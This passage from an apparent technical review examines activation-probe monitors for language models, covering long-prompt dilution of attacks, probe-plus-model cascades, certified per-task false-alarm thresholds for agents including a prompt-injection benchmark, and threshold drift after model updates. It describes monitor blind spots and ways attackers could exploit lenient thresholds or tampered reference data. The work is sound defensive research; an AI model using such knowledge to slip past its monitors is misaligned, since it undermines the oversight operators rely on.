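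That probe scores each token and keeps a running average, giving equal weight to the new score and the previous average. The highest running average becomes the score for the whole input. The averaging smooths the scores only slightly because the latest token always has half the weight. If one token in a passage scores 5 and all the others score −5, that token raises the running average to zero. It would raise Anthropic's average over 16 tokens only to about −4.4.

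The worst result came from a design called MultiMax. It has 20 separate scorers, called heads, and adds up the highest score each one gives to any token. A harmful sentence can therefore stand out however much code surrounds it, and the probe missed none of the very long attacks. But long harmless code also gives each head many more chances to produce a high score. False alarms rose from 1.1% on short prompts to 82.1% on very long ones, roughly the rate that 150 independent chances of a false alarm at 1.1% each would produce.

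Averaging the scores over all tokens avoids this problem but causes the probe to miss short attacks in long prompts. If a 100-token attack is in a 900,000-token prompt, and its tokens score 5 while the rest score −5, the average is −4.999. A threshold that doesn't flag ordinary code won't flag this prompt either. The linear probe that used this average raised false alarms on only 0.5% of very long prompts, but missed 99.1% of the attacks.

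An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average. This helps on short inputs, but on long ones, hundreds of thousands of unimportant tokens can together outweigh a few important ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the design as raising too many alarms on long inputs, but in its main results the probe raised no false alarms on very long ordinary prompts and missed 87.9% of very long attacks.

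The selected probe is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the input and computes a weighted average within each window:

window average = sum of (weight × token score) / sum of weights

The probe uses the highest window average as its score, so text outside that window can't dilute an attack. A stray high-scoring token matters less unless the probe also gives it a high weight. False alarms rose from 0.7% on short prompts to 1.2% on very long ones, and the probe missed 3.0% of the very long attacks.

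An attention probe trained directly on long inputs performed similarly to the rolling-window probe, which needed only short training examples. The attention probe had a false alarm rate of 1.2% on very long ordinary prompts and missed 1.3% of the attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

The overall scores help show how badly long prompts can affect probes that looked usable on short ones. The published scores match a weighted average of the mean errors on ordinary prompts, hard negatives and attacks, with weights of 50, 2 and 5 respectively. A monitor that never raised an alarm would therefore have an error of 5/57, or 8.8%. The linear probe with a running average scored 8.6%, barely better than having no monitor, and the 20-head MultiMax probe scored 38.1%.

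An operator could also set a separate threshold for long inputs, but calibrating it requires enough long benign examples. The test included 812 very long ordinary prompts, and the selected probe's false alarm rate of 1.2% corresponds to ten false alarms. 812 prompts are too few to set a threshold for a rate of 0.1%, because fewer than one false alarm would be expected at that rate.

### A cascade with two thresholds

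The researchers combined the probe with a language model to reduce errors further. Their cascade has a lower and an upper threshold:

- Below the lower threshold, the input passes.
- Above the upper threshold, the probe raises an alarm by itself.
- Between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash makes the decision.

The best combination sent about 8% of cases to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix) and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The share sent to Flash could differ on live traffic, because it depends on how many inputs have uncertain scores, and attacks are far more common in the test data than in normal traffic.

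To find good thresholds, the researchers started with a system that sent every input to Flash. At each step, they let the probe either clear some of the lowest-scoring inputs or flag some of the highest-scoring ones, choosing the option that added the least error per call to Flash saved. Some steps reduced the error because the probe correctly classified inputs that Flash misclassified. One version of the cascade outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

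An operator with a fixed budget could switch randomly between two pairs of thresholds to get an intermediate cost. The researchers warn that attackers could resubmit a request until they got the more lenient pair. The cascade with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this design raises an alarm on any input with a high enough probe score without having a second model check it. Suppose half of all attacks score above that threshold and 1 in 100,000 inputs is an attack. For half of these unchecked alarms to be correct, the probe could flag only about 5 in a million benign inputs at that level. Even if none of the 33,132 ordinary test prompts had crossed the upper threshold, this would show only that the rate was below about 90 in a million. Sending the highest-scoring inputs to Flash as well would add little computation, since they are a small share of traffic,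 and would catch some of the false alarms.

The cascade's advantage is also uncertain. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the ranking of the methods. The probe intervals show how much the result might change with a new set of training runs, while the Flash intervals reflect the limited size of the test set. The probe intervals therefore leave out sampling error from the test data, which is substantial for hard negatives.

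The researchers say they set the cascade's thresholds on validation data, but they also say they produced the plotted comparison by trying different thresholds and measuring the error on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but it still slightly favours the cascade over Flash alone, which had no threshold to adjust. They also tried eight other prompts for the language models, but these mostly traded false alarms for misses, and none reduced both.

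### Choosing among 100 training runs

Two probes with the same design can perform differently because training starts from random weights. The researchers trained each design 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They then reported its error on separate test data, which avoids understating the error by choosing and measuring on the same data.

This selection lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical run, but the median improvement was only 0.3 points. For the linear probe with a running average, the selected version did slightly worse than the typical one. The validation data contained no long inputs or hard negatives, so a version could score well on that data and still raise many false alarms on such inputs. Changing the design made a bigger difference. A typical run of the best design had a test error of 2.5%, compared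 with 6.4% for the linear probe that averages over all tokens.

Some selection bias remains because the researchers picked the rolling-window design after comparing test results. In repeated simulations of the whole selection process, it beat the older designs almost every time (both linear baselines in all simulations and the ordinary attention probe in more than 99%). But it beat the strongest alternative in only 51% of simulations, which gives little reason to prefer it to that design.

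An alternative probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 probe designs. Its final probe raised false alarms on 0.1% of short ordinary prompts and 5.4% of short hard negatives, but it missed more attacks than the selected probe in most of the test sets. The researchers believe much of the search's early progress came from lucky random starts, and the gains on test data were smaller than those measured during the search. Searching over thousands of designs can overfit the validation data even if no single design does.

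### Deployment in Gemini

The researchers say their findings informed Google's successful deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't report the production thresholds, the share of live traffic that raises an alarm, or what happens to a user who triggers one. The 0.7% false alarm rate comes from test prompts, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate on live traffic, especially if the production system checks alarms before acting on them.

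Google had reasons to accept some false alarms about cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set of difficult cybersecurity tests, but none of the 13 in a newer set. The model reached the company's early-warning level for help with serious cyberattacks, but not the level it considers critical. Google DeepMind kept its cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

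## Activation monitors on agents: setting a threshold per task

An agent can take hundreds of steps on one task and may retry it several times, so a monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an October 2026 audit by Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud, tests whether activation monitors are still useful when an operator counts false alarms per whole task or request. Gao examined four settings and required recall of at least 80% at target false alarm rates of 5% and 10%. No monitor met that standard, although the best had an AUROC of 0.957.

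### One task, many chances for a false alarm

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 5% of an agent's harmless attempts, and the agent makes ten harmless attempts at a task. If the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 attempts, it is about 64%.

Alarms on the same task are rarely independent, because the attempts share a prompt, tools and data. If each task triggers an alarm on all its attempts or on none, the rate per task stays at 5%. If no two attempts at the same task ever trigger an alarm together, the rates add up to 50%. In general, for *n* attempts with a false alarm rate of *p* each,

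*p* ≤ false alarm rate per task ≤ the smaller of *np* and 1

An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per task from the rate per attempt, however many attempts the tester measures. To find the rate per task, the tester has to group the attempts by task.

Operators should count alarms by the unit that someone has to review, such as an attempt or a task. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out that someone must investigate each false alarm before dismissing it. If an alarm on any attempt sends the whole task to a reviewer, the operator should count alarms by task. To flag only 5% of harmless ten-attempt tasks, a monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per attempt, assuming false alarms are independent across attempts.

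*ConfGuard* (2026) measured the effect of calibrating on the wrong unit, using a monitor for language-model agents that help plan machine maintenance. The monitor was meant to escalate at most 5% of the time windows in which a machine was healthy. With thresholds calibrated on individual windows, it escalated an average of 9.8% of these windows for machines that ran until they failed. Calibrating on each machine's whole history brought the rate below 5%.

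An average false alarm rate per task can still hide large differences between short and long tasks. If every step has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-step task has a 2% chance of at least one, and a 500-step task has a 39% chance. If one task in ten is long and the rest are short, the average per task is 5.7%, but the long tasks account for about 70% of the false alarms.

### Deriving a certified threshold

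Gao's method needs only benign tasks. The operator records the monitor's highest score on each task, ranks these maximums, and uses one of the highest as the threshold. A task raises an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the operator doesn't have to model how the scores within a task depend on one another.

To decide which one, let α be the target rate, *m* the number of benign tasks, and *c* the score that exactly a share α of all benign tasks exceed. If the threshold is the *r*-th highest maximum, it is too low only when fewer than *r* of the *m* tasks exceed *c*. Each task exceeds *c* with probability α, so

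probability that the true rate exceeds α = sum of C(*m*, *j*) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ for *j* from 0 to *r* − 1

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tasks out of *m*. Gao states the same result differently: if no scores are tied, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters *r* and *m* − *r* + 1. The operator picks the largest *r* that keeps the probability at or below 5%. This gives the lowest threshold that meets the target with 95% confidence.

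With 100 benign tasks and a 5% target, a threshold set at the second-highest task maximum has a 3.7% chance of being too low, and one set at the third-highest has an 11.8% chance. The operator must therefore use the second-highest, which only one of the 100 tasks exceeds.

With too few tasks, even the highest maximum is unsafe, and the method sets no threshold at all. The highest maximum is too low only if all *m* tasks score below *c*, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability to at most δ, the operator needs

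*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Target false alarm rate per task | Benign tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

These minimums give very cautious thresholds. The actual false alarm rate averages about a third of the target, which lowers recall. With 30,000 benign tasks instead of 2,995, an operator with a 0.1% target could let 20 of them exceed the threshold, and the actual rate would average about 0.07%.

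The table counts separate benign tasks, so running the same task again does not increase the count. The chat service in the running example could collect 3 million conversations in about seven hours, but few operators run agents at anything near that scale. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution.

Gao acknowledges that the statistical methods are older than language-model monitoring. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the highest score per run and the minimum-sample formula to agents.

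### Results in the four settings

Two of the settings involve no agent. In one, the monitor classifies whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. In the other, it predicts, before Llama-3.2-3B (a small language model) has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request.

The third setting uses AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the data that an agent's tools return. The monitor reads the activations of Qwen2.5-7B just after the agent receives the hidden instruction and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The alarm unit is a case, which consists of ten attempts at the same task with the same hidden instruction. The fourth setting uses ST-WebAgentBench, where the monitor predicts whether a web agent will fail at a task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The alarm unit in this setting is a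 task template, which covers several variants of one task.

In each setting, Gao tested a monitor based on the visible text, a probe on the activations, and a combination of the two. The table shows results for the combination.

| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and recall at the 5% target | False alarms and recall at the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
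| Refusal prediction | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% target, adding them to the text monitor raised recall from 38% to 64% on high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% on refusals. They added nothing on AgentDojo, where the text monitor alone and the combination caught the same 22 of 38 positive cases at the 10% target.

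Gao also notes that a model's activations are fully determined by the text it has read, so an ideal monitor with unlimited data and computing power could do as well from the text alone. The gains from activations show that the relevant information was easier to extract with a probe than with those text monitors, not that the text lacked it.

The AgentDojo monitor that caught none of the 38 positive cases despite an AUROC of 0.922 was a secondary probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request. It caught four at the 10% target. The AUROC and recall differ so much partly because the AUROC measures how well the probe ranked individual attempts, while the recall counts cases. The main activation probe, which used only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 when Gao ranked cases, and caught two of the 38 at the 5% target.

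### Why the thresholds failed

The ST-WebAgentBench calibration set had only 23 benign templates, but the formula requires 59 for a 5% false alarm target and 29 for 10%. The lowest false alarm rate that 23 templates can certify is about 12%. This shortage is easy to miss because the test data had 2,237 scored steps from 173 valid runs, but those runs covered only 28 benign templates. The monitor raised no false alarms because it had no threshold, so its false alarm rate of zero is not evidence that it works.

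For refusal prediction, the main problem was that the scores of positive and benign requests overlapped. With 372 benign requests, the certified threshold was close to an ordinary one. Even at an uncertified 5% threshold, the activation probe would have caught only 75% of refusals. Moving more data into the calibration set didn't solve the problem, which only a better score could fix.

The high-stakes monitor had both problems. Its threshold for a 5% target was the highest of 69 benign scores, and its false alarm rate on the test was only 0.7%. With a 10% target, it caught 74% at a false alarm rate of 2.3%, so with more calibration data it could probably catch at least that many at an actual false alarm rate of 5%.

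AgentDojo's 10% threshold failed because the test cases differed from the calibration cases. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 benign maximums, so about four of the 75 benign test cases should have exceeded it. The activation probe flagged 14 (18.7%), and the other two monitors flagged 15 each (20%). Gao calculates that if both sets came from the same distribution, 14 or more would exceed the threshold 0.17% of the time. Both sets used the same model and software but different user tasks.

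That probability is likely too low. AgentDojo builds its cases by pairing user tasks with hidden instructions, so several cases can share a user task, and their false alarms may occur together. Fourteen false alarms would then be less surprising, but the 100 calibration cases would also provide less independent evidence than the formula assumes.

False alarms also varied by type of task. At the 5% target, both of the text monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where it flagged 14% of benign cases, compared with 2.7% overall.

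A monitor with a higher AUROC can also have lower recall and more false alarms at a given target rate. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to optimize its ranking of requests only at false alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% target its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. However, Gao had already examined the test data used in this experiment, and a similar attempt at the 5% target reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

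### Limits of the audit

The AgentDojo results depend heavily on attempting every task ten times, which few agents do. When Gao recalculated them using only the first attempt at each task, the text monitor caught 36% of positive cases at the 5% target instead of 5%, and the combination caught 14% instead of 3%. Gao also used each of the ten attempts alone, and only four had enough benign cases to set a 5% threshold. At the 10% target, the combination caught anywhere from 0% to 96% of positive cases, depending on which attempt was used. The ten-attempt calculation also scores every attempt, whereas a real system might stop at the first alarm.

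The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests both fell just short of the sizes Gao had set in advance, with 38 positive cases instead of 40 and 28 benign templates instead of 29. Catching none of 38 cases is consistent with a true recall of up to about 9%. The activation probe's false alarm rate was 18.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.6% to 29.3%.

The meaning of "benign" matters even more for interpreting the AgentDojo figures. Every case contains an attack, and an attempt counts as benign if the agent ignored it. An operator might want an alarm on a failed attack, even though these figures count it as false. The false alarm rate could be very different on tasks with no attack, which would make up nearly all real traffic.

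Gao had seen results on the high-stakes and refusal data before the audit, and 207 of the 969 refusal test requests also appeared in the training data. Excluding them lowered recall at the 5% target only from 72% to 71%. Both agent tests used one layer of one small model. The four settings aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

### Other guaranteed thresholds

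An operator can set a lower threshold by accepting a weaker guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, which limits the false alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. For false alarms, this means raising an alarm when the conformal p-value of a sequence's most suspicious score is no higher than the target. A 5% target then needs 19 benign sequences instead of 59. With 100 sequences, four can exceed the threshold, compared with one under Gao's method. But the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of calibration sets of 100 sequences. Schirmer's team also tested a stricter version that, like Gao's method, meets the target for most calibration sets.

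Several other methods apply the average guarantee to the highest score in each run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses it for a probe on the activations of a model that controls a robot. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to predict when an agent will fail, based on the text of its actions and their results. ConformalGuard, the email filter by Bista and colleagues, makes one decision per email, so false alarms can't accumulate over steps.

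| Work | Alarm unit | Target met | Target | Measured false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* | Input, request or case | For 95% of calibration sets | 10% | 2% to 20% |
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Agent run | For most calibration sets | 40% | 31% |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Solution, reply or conversation | On average, or for most calibration sets | 5% to 50% | Within target |
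| Huang and colleagues | Agent run | On average | 10% | 7% to 13% |
| Bista and colleagues | Email | On average | 1% | 0.1% to 0.8% |

The Sadhuka row describes one test, on questions that require several steps of research. All these guarantees require future benign cases to resemble those in the calibration set. The averaged guarantees need only exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new cases would make no statistical difference. The stricter ones generally also assume that the cases are independent.

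Some methods need a further assumption. One version of E-valuator sets its threshold by theory instead of from the highest scores of benign runs. It is valid only if it uses the exact value for how much more likely each sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, but in practice it has to estimate that value. When Schirmer and colleagues tested this version on a weaker model's mathematics, its false alarm rate exceeded the targets of 5% and 10%.

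A valid threshold can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. In the test by Sadhuka and colleagues, a certified threshold on the raw scores caught 36% of failed runs, with a false alarm rate of 12%. When they combined the scores from successive steps into a better measure of evidence before setting the threshold, recall rose to 78% and the false alarm rate stayed within the 40% target. Bista and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4o, which produced so few distinct scores that they had to use a very strict threshold. It caught only 56% of unwanted emails. Averaging three randomly sampled scores per email raised this to 73%.

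Operators who care more about misses can reverse the procedure. Schirmer's team calibrated on harmful sequences to limit the share the monitor missed and accepted whatever false alarm rate resulted. This needs many harmful examples, which are much harder to collect than benign ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, do without a separate calibration set. Their system learns simple rules from past runs, such as whether an agent keeps repeating actions that failed, and stops a run once enough evidence accumulates. The guarantee on its false alarm rate requires exchangeability and stability, meaning that leaving out one training run would barely change the monitor's behaviour. In a test on software repairs, the system stopped 29 of 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of 22 that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 13.6%. With only 34 successful runs to learn from,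 a simplified form of the paper's bound would guarantee only a false alarm rate below about 37%, even under favourable assumptions.

The agent results suggest that new tasks, which a deployed agent receives every day, are the greatest difficulty. Huang and colleagues stayed close to their 10% target, and chance could explain most of the excess in the worst case. But they split the data so that every test task also appeared in training, and in two of the four benchmarks every task appeared in the calibration set too. Gao tested on new user tasks, and the false alarm rate was about twice the target.

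Bista and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with email. When they set a 1% threshold for one classifier using Enron messages, it flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages in another collection. The ConformalGuard paper shows that the false alarm rate after such a shift is at most the target plus the total variation distance between old and new benign traffic, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is one percentage point, a 1% target allows a false alarm rate of up to 2%, but a 0.1% target allows up to 1.1%, 11 times the intended rate.

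## Thresholds left in place when the model is updated

A monitor's false alarm rate can also change when the developer updates the model, even if users keep sending the same prompts. The probe and threshold were fitted to the old model's activations, and the new model produces different ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect across 16 public model updates. The false alarm rate often changed by a factor of two or more, while AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, barely changed.

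### The same probe before and after an update

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold so that 1% of benign prompts would raise an alarm. They then rescored the same test prompts on a later version of the model without changing the probes or thresholds. Because the result depends partly on which benign prompts set the threshold, they averaged over 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts into calibration and test sets, and over five probes trained on different subsets of the training data.

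The first phase covered seven updates. Six turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, and the seventh replaced the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. Two of the updates were also tested on a second collection of prompts, for a total of nine test cells. The second phase covered nine updates, with one cell each. Four were new releases of chat models, and five were successive stages in training a chat model.

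In the first phase, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells. In the second, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table shows eight of the 18 cells.

| Phase | Update | False alarm rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| 1 | Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
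| 1 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| 2 | OLMo 2 7B, first to second stage of chat training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| 2 | Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
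| 2 | Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false alarm rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the random divisions, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages. That cell's AUROC fell by 0.0058, and AUROC changed by no more than that in the other 17 cells.

Recall rose in all ten cells where false alarms doubled, so those monitors also caught more of the harmful prompts. The change in the last row is more dangerous, because the monitor missed about a quarter of harmful prompts before the update and nearly two-thirds afterwards. An operator who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement.

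The overall false alarm rate can also hide a change on hard negatives. When Phi-3 mini was updated to Phi-3.5 mini, the probe's overall rate rose by only 17%, but it raised 2.2 times as many alarms on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

### How false alarms can multiply while AUROC stays the same

Suppose that benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores follow one of the same width with a mean of 2. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false alarm rate. An update then changes every score in the same way:

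| Change to every score | False alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Add 1 | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 4% | 58% | 0.92 |
| Multiply by 1.3, then add 1 | 15% | 84% | 0.92 |

None of these changes affects the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. The threshold stays at 2.33 while the benign scores move towards it or spread across it. Real updates don't move every prompt equally, so the measured AUROCs changed a little.

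A shift in scores multiplies the false alarm rate by more when the threshold is strict, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster further from its mean. Adding 1 to every score multiplies a 5% false alarm rate by about 5 and a 0.1% rate by about 18. In the running example, which has the 0.1% rate, false alarms would rise from 10,000 to about 183,000 a day. Shire and Kim found the same tendency. With a 5% target, the false alarm rate at least doubled in five of the 18 cells, compared with ten at the stricter target, and the largest increase was about fivefold.

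To test this explanation, they built a two-moment model, named after the two quantities it uses, the mean and the standard deviation. It converts each benign prompt's old score into a predicted new one:

predicted score = new mean + (old score − old mean) × (new standard deviation / old standard deviation)

The predicted false alarm rate is the share of predicted scores that reach the old threshold. The method calculates the new mean and standard deviation by scoring the same benign prompts on the updated model, so it can explain a change after the update but can't forecast one.

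For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded how well they expected the model to fit before they scored anything. They tested nine updates at seven layers each. In 90.5% of these 63 cases, the predicted change in the false alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Most cases were easy to predict because the rate barely changed. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was close in 17. A simpler version that ignored the change in spread was close in only nine, so updates change the spread of the scores as well as shifting them.

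The reason benign scores often move upwards is less clear. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B briefly on general instructions and, separately, on two collections of safety examples. After 25 training steps, the highest false alarm rate at any layer was 1.6 times its target with the general instructions and 21 times with one of the safety collections. The other safety collection had an even larger effect, but it contained some of the test prompts. Each result comes from a single training run. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

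### Checks an operator can run after an update

An operator could keep a set of labelled prompts and compare the probe's AUROC before and after each update. Shire and Kim tested a rule of this kind, which raises an alert if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. They compared it with three checks that need only stored benign prompts:

- Direct counting runs the stored prompts through the new model and counts how many reach the old threshold.
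- The estimated-rate check finds the mean and standard deviation of their old and new scores, and uses bell curves to estimate how much the false alarm rate has changed.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for any difference between the old and new distributions of scores.

They applied these checks to 156 layer cells from the first phase. Each cell is one update on one collection of prompts at one layer. A cell counted as damaged if its false alarm rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half. On average, about 103 cells were damaged.

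| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct counting | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The distribution test raised an alert on nearly half of the undamaged cells because it responds to changes anywhere in the scores, including changes far below the threshold, which don't affect alarms. An operator who relied on it would often investigate updates that had done no harm.

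Direct counting is the most natural check, and its mistakes come mainly from small numbers. At a 1% target, only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts reach the threshold, so chance alone can change the count considerably. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of benign examples needed:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*² × false alarm rate)

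where *r* is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 examples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. For the 8 in a million that the running example needs, the operator would have to run most of a day's conversations through the new model again.

### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has changed, the operator can calculate a new threshold from the same stored prompts. This requires no new labels or changes to the probe, but the operator must have kept the prompts, not just their old scores. In the nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less precise. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the false alarm rate after a reset has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

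Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old recall. For Mistral 7B, recall had risen from 40% to 79% under the old threshold, and the new threshold reduced it to 35%, because the updated model's scores separated harmful and benign prompts slightly less well at the new threshold's false alarm rate. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy when all scores shifted together, but only 17% to 37% when noise weakened the signal. Fixing the weakened signal would require a better probe.

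Berlin, of Cisco, describes resetting thresholds as a routine part of each release of a security classifier. His method converts raw scores to a fixed scale on which a cut-off of 0.5 always gives a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a cut-off of 0.7 gives 0.01%. Other software can then keep the same cut-offs when the classifier changes. The conversion uses only benign examples, and benign traffic changes more slowly than attacks. On credit card transactions held out of the calibration, the actual rates were within 2.3% of their targets down to a rate of 0.1%.

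Unlabelled live traffic is a worse reference than stored benign prompts because its share of harmful prompts can change. One method keeps the flag rate constant. For example, if the old threshold flagged the top 1.4% of traffic, the new one does too. This worked well in Shire and Kim's tests when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts took up most of the fixed number of alarms. The false alarm rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%.

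The size of this error depends on how common harm is compared with alarms. In the running example, with a flag rate of 0.1%, harmful conversations would make up at most 5% of alarms after a fivefold rise in harm. If the service flagged only 16 conversations in a million, half of them correctly, the same rise would produce more harmful conversations than alarms.

A second method adjusts the activations instead of the threshold. The probe measures each activation relative to its average in the training data, half of which was harmful. After the update, the operator recalculates these averages on the new model. When the new averages come from live traffic that is 99% benign, the average benign prompt falls in the middle of the scale, at the probe's boundary. False alarm rates rose to between 5 and 24 times their target. In eight of the nine cells, this was worse than making no repair.

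Resetting the threshold on benign prompts gives a formal guarantee only if the prompts resemble future benign traffic and the operator allows for sampling error. The prompts' scores must also come from the updated model. For 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is at most 1%, the method used for certified agent thresholds would let only four of 1,000 stored prompts raise an alarm, instead of ten. It is harder to ensure that the prompts resemble future traffic, as the shift between calibration and test tasks on AgentDojo showed. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study, *The Base Case*, in which resetting restored the intended rate only when the benign prompts came from the population used to validate the original threshold. A more capable model may also attract new uses that old prompts don't represent. The operator must also protect the reference data from tampering, since anyone who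 can alter it can weaken the monitor.

### How far these results apply

All the models in Shire and Kim's study are open and have at most 9 billion parameters. Most of the probes are linear, but a small neural network gave similar results. Its false alarms at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells. In four of the ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, the increase was close to the cutoff and fell below it in some of the random divisions.

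The difference between the phases doesn't show that later updates are safer. The first phase fed raw text to every model, while the second used each chat model's own conversation format. The updates were also of different kinds, and only those in the second phase were chosen by a rule fixed in advance. In both second-phase cells that doubled, the input format changed along with the model.

The results also depend on where the probe reads the activations. Shire and Kim normally averaged them over the user's message. When they used only the last position in the prompt, the false alarm rate didn't double in any second-phase cell, and it fell by more than half in three. An operator therefore can't assume that an update will change the false alarm rate in a particular direction.

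### Fine-tuned, distilled and compressed models

Other studies from 2026 found that some updates also damage a monitor's ranking of inputs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested four kinds of probe on two models after fine-tuning and after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the fine-tuned cases and in 1% to 3% of the quantised ones. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the median loss of recall ranged from 3 to 12 percentage points across the four kinds.

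The AUROC rule that Shire and Kim tested comes from Duan's criteria, and it suits this kind of damage much better. The two studies differ on how common such damage is. The median AUROC fell by about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's fine-tuning runs, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and the reason for the gap is unknown.

Duan found that the information usually survives fine-tuning, since retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Realignment, a repair that needs no labels, runs the same prompts through both models and fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones. It repaired all 111 damaged cases, judged by AUROC. But when Shire and Kim tested two versions, the false alarm rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one and in 13 of the other, so operators still need to measure the false alarm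 rate after realigning a probe.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried to make probes more durable by replacing raw activations with the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a fixed set of reference prompts. These probes kept more of their AUROC than standard ones after the model was fine-tuned, but AUROC doesn't show whether an old threshold would still work. *NeuroFilter* (2026) found that privacy probes lost accuracy at most layers when moved from Qwen2.5 7B to its chat version, and recommended retraining them after fine-tuning.

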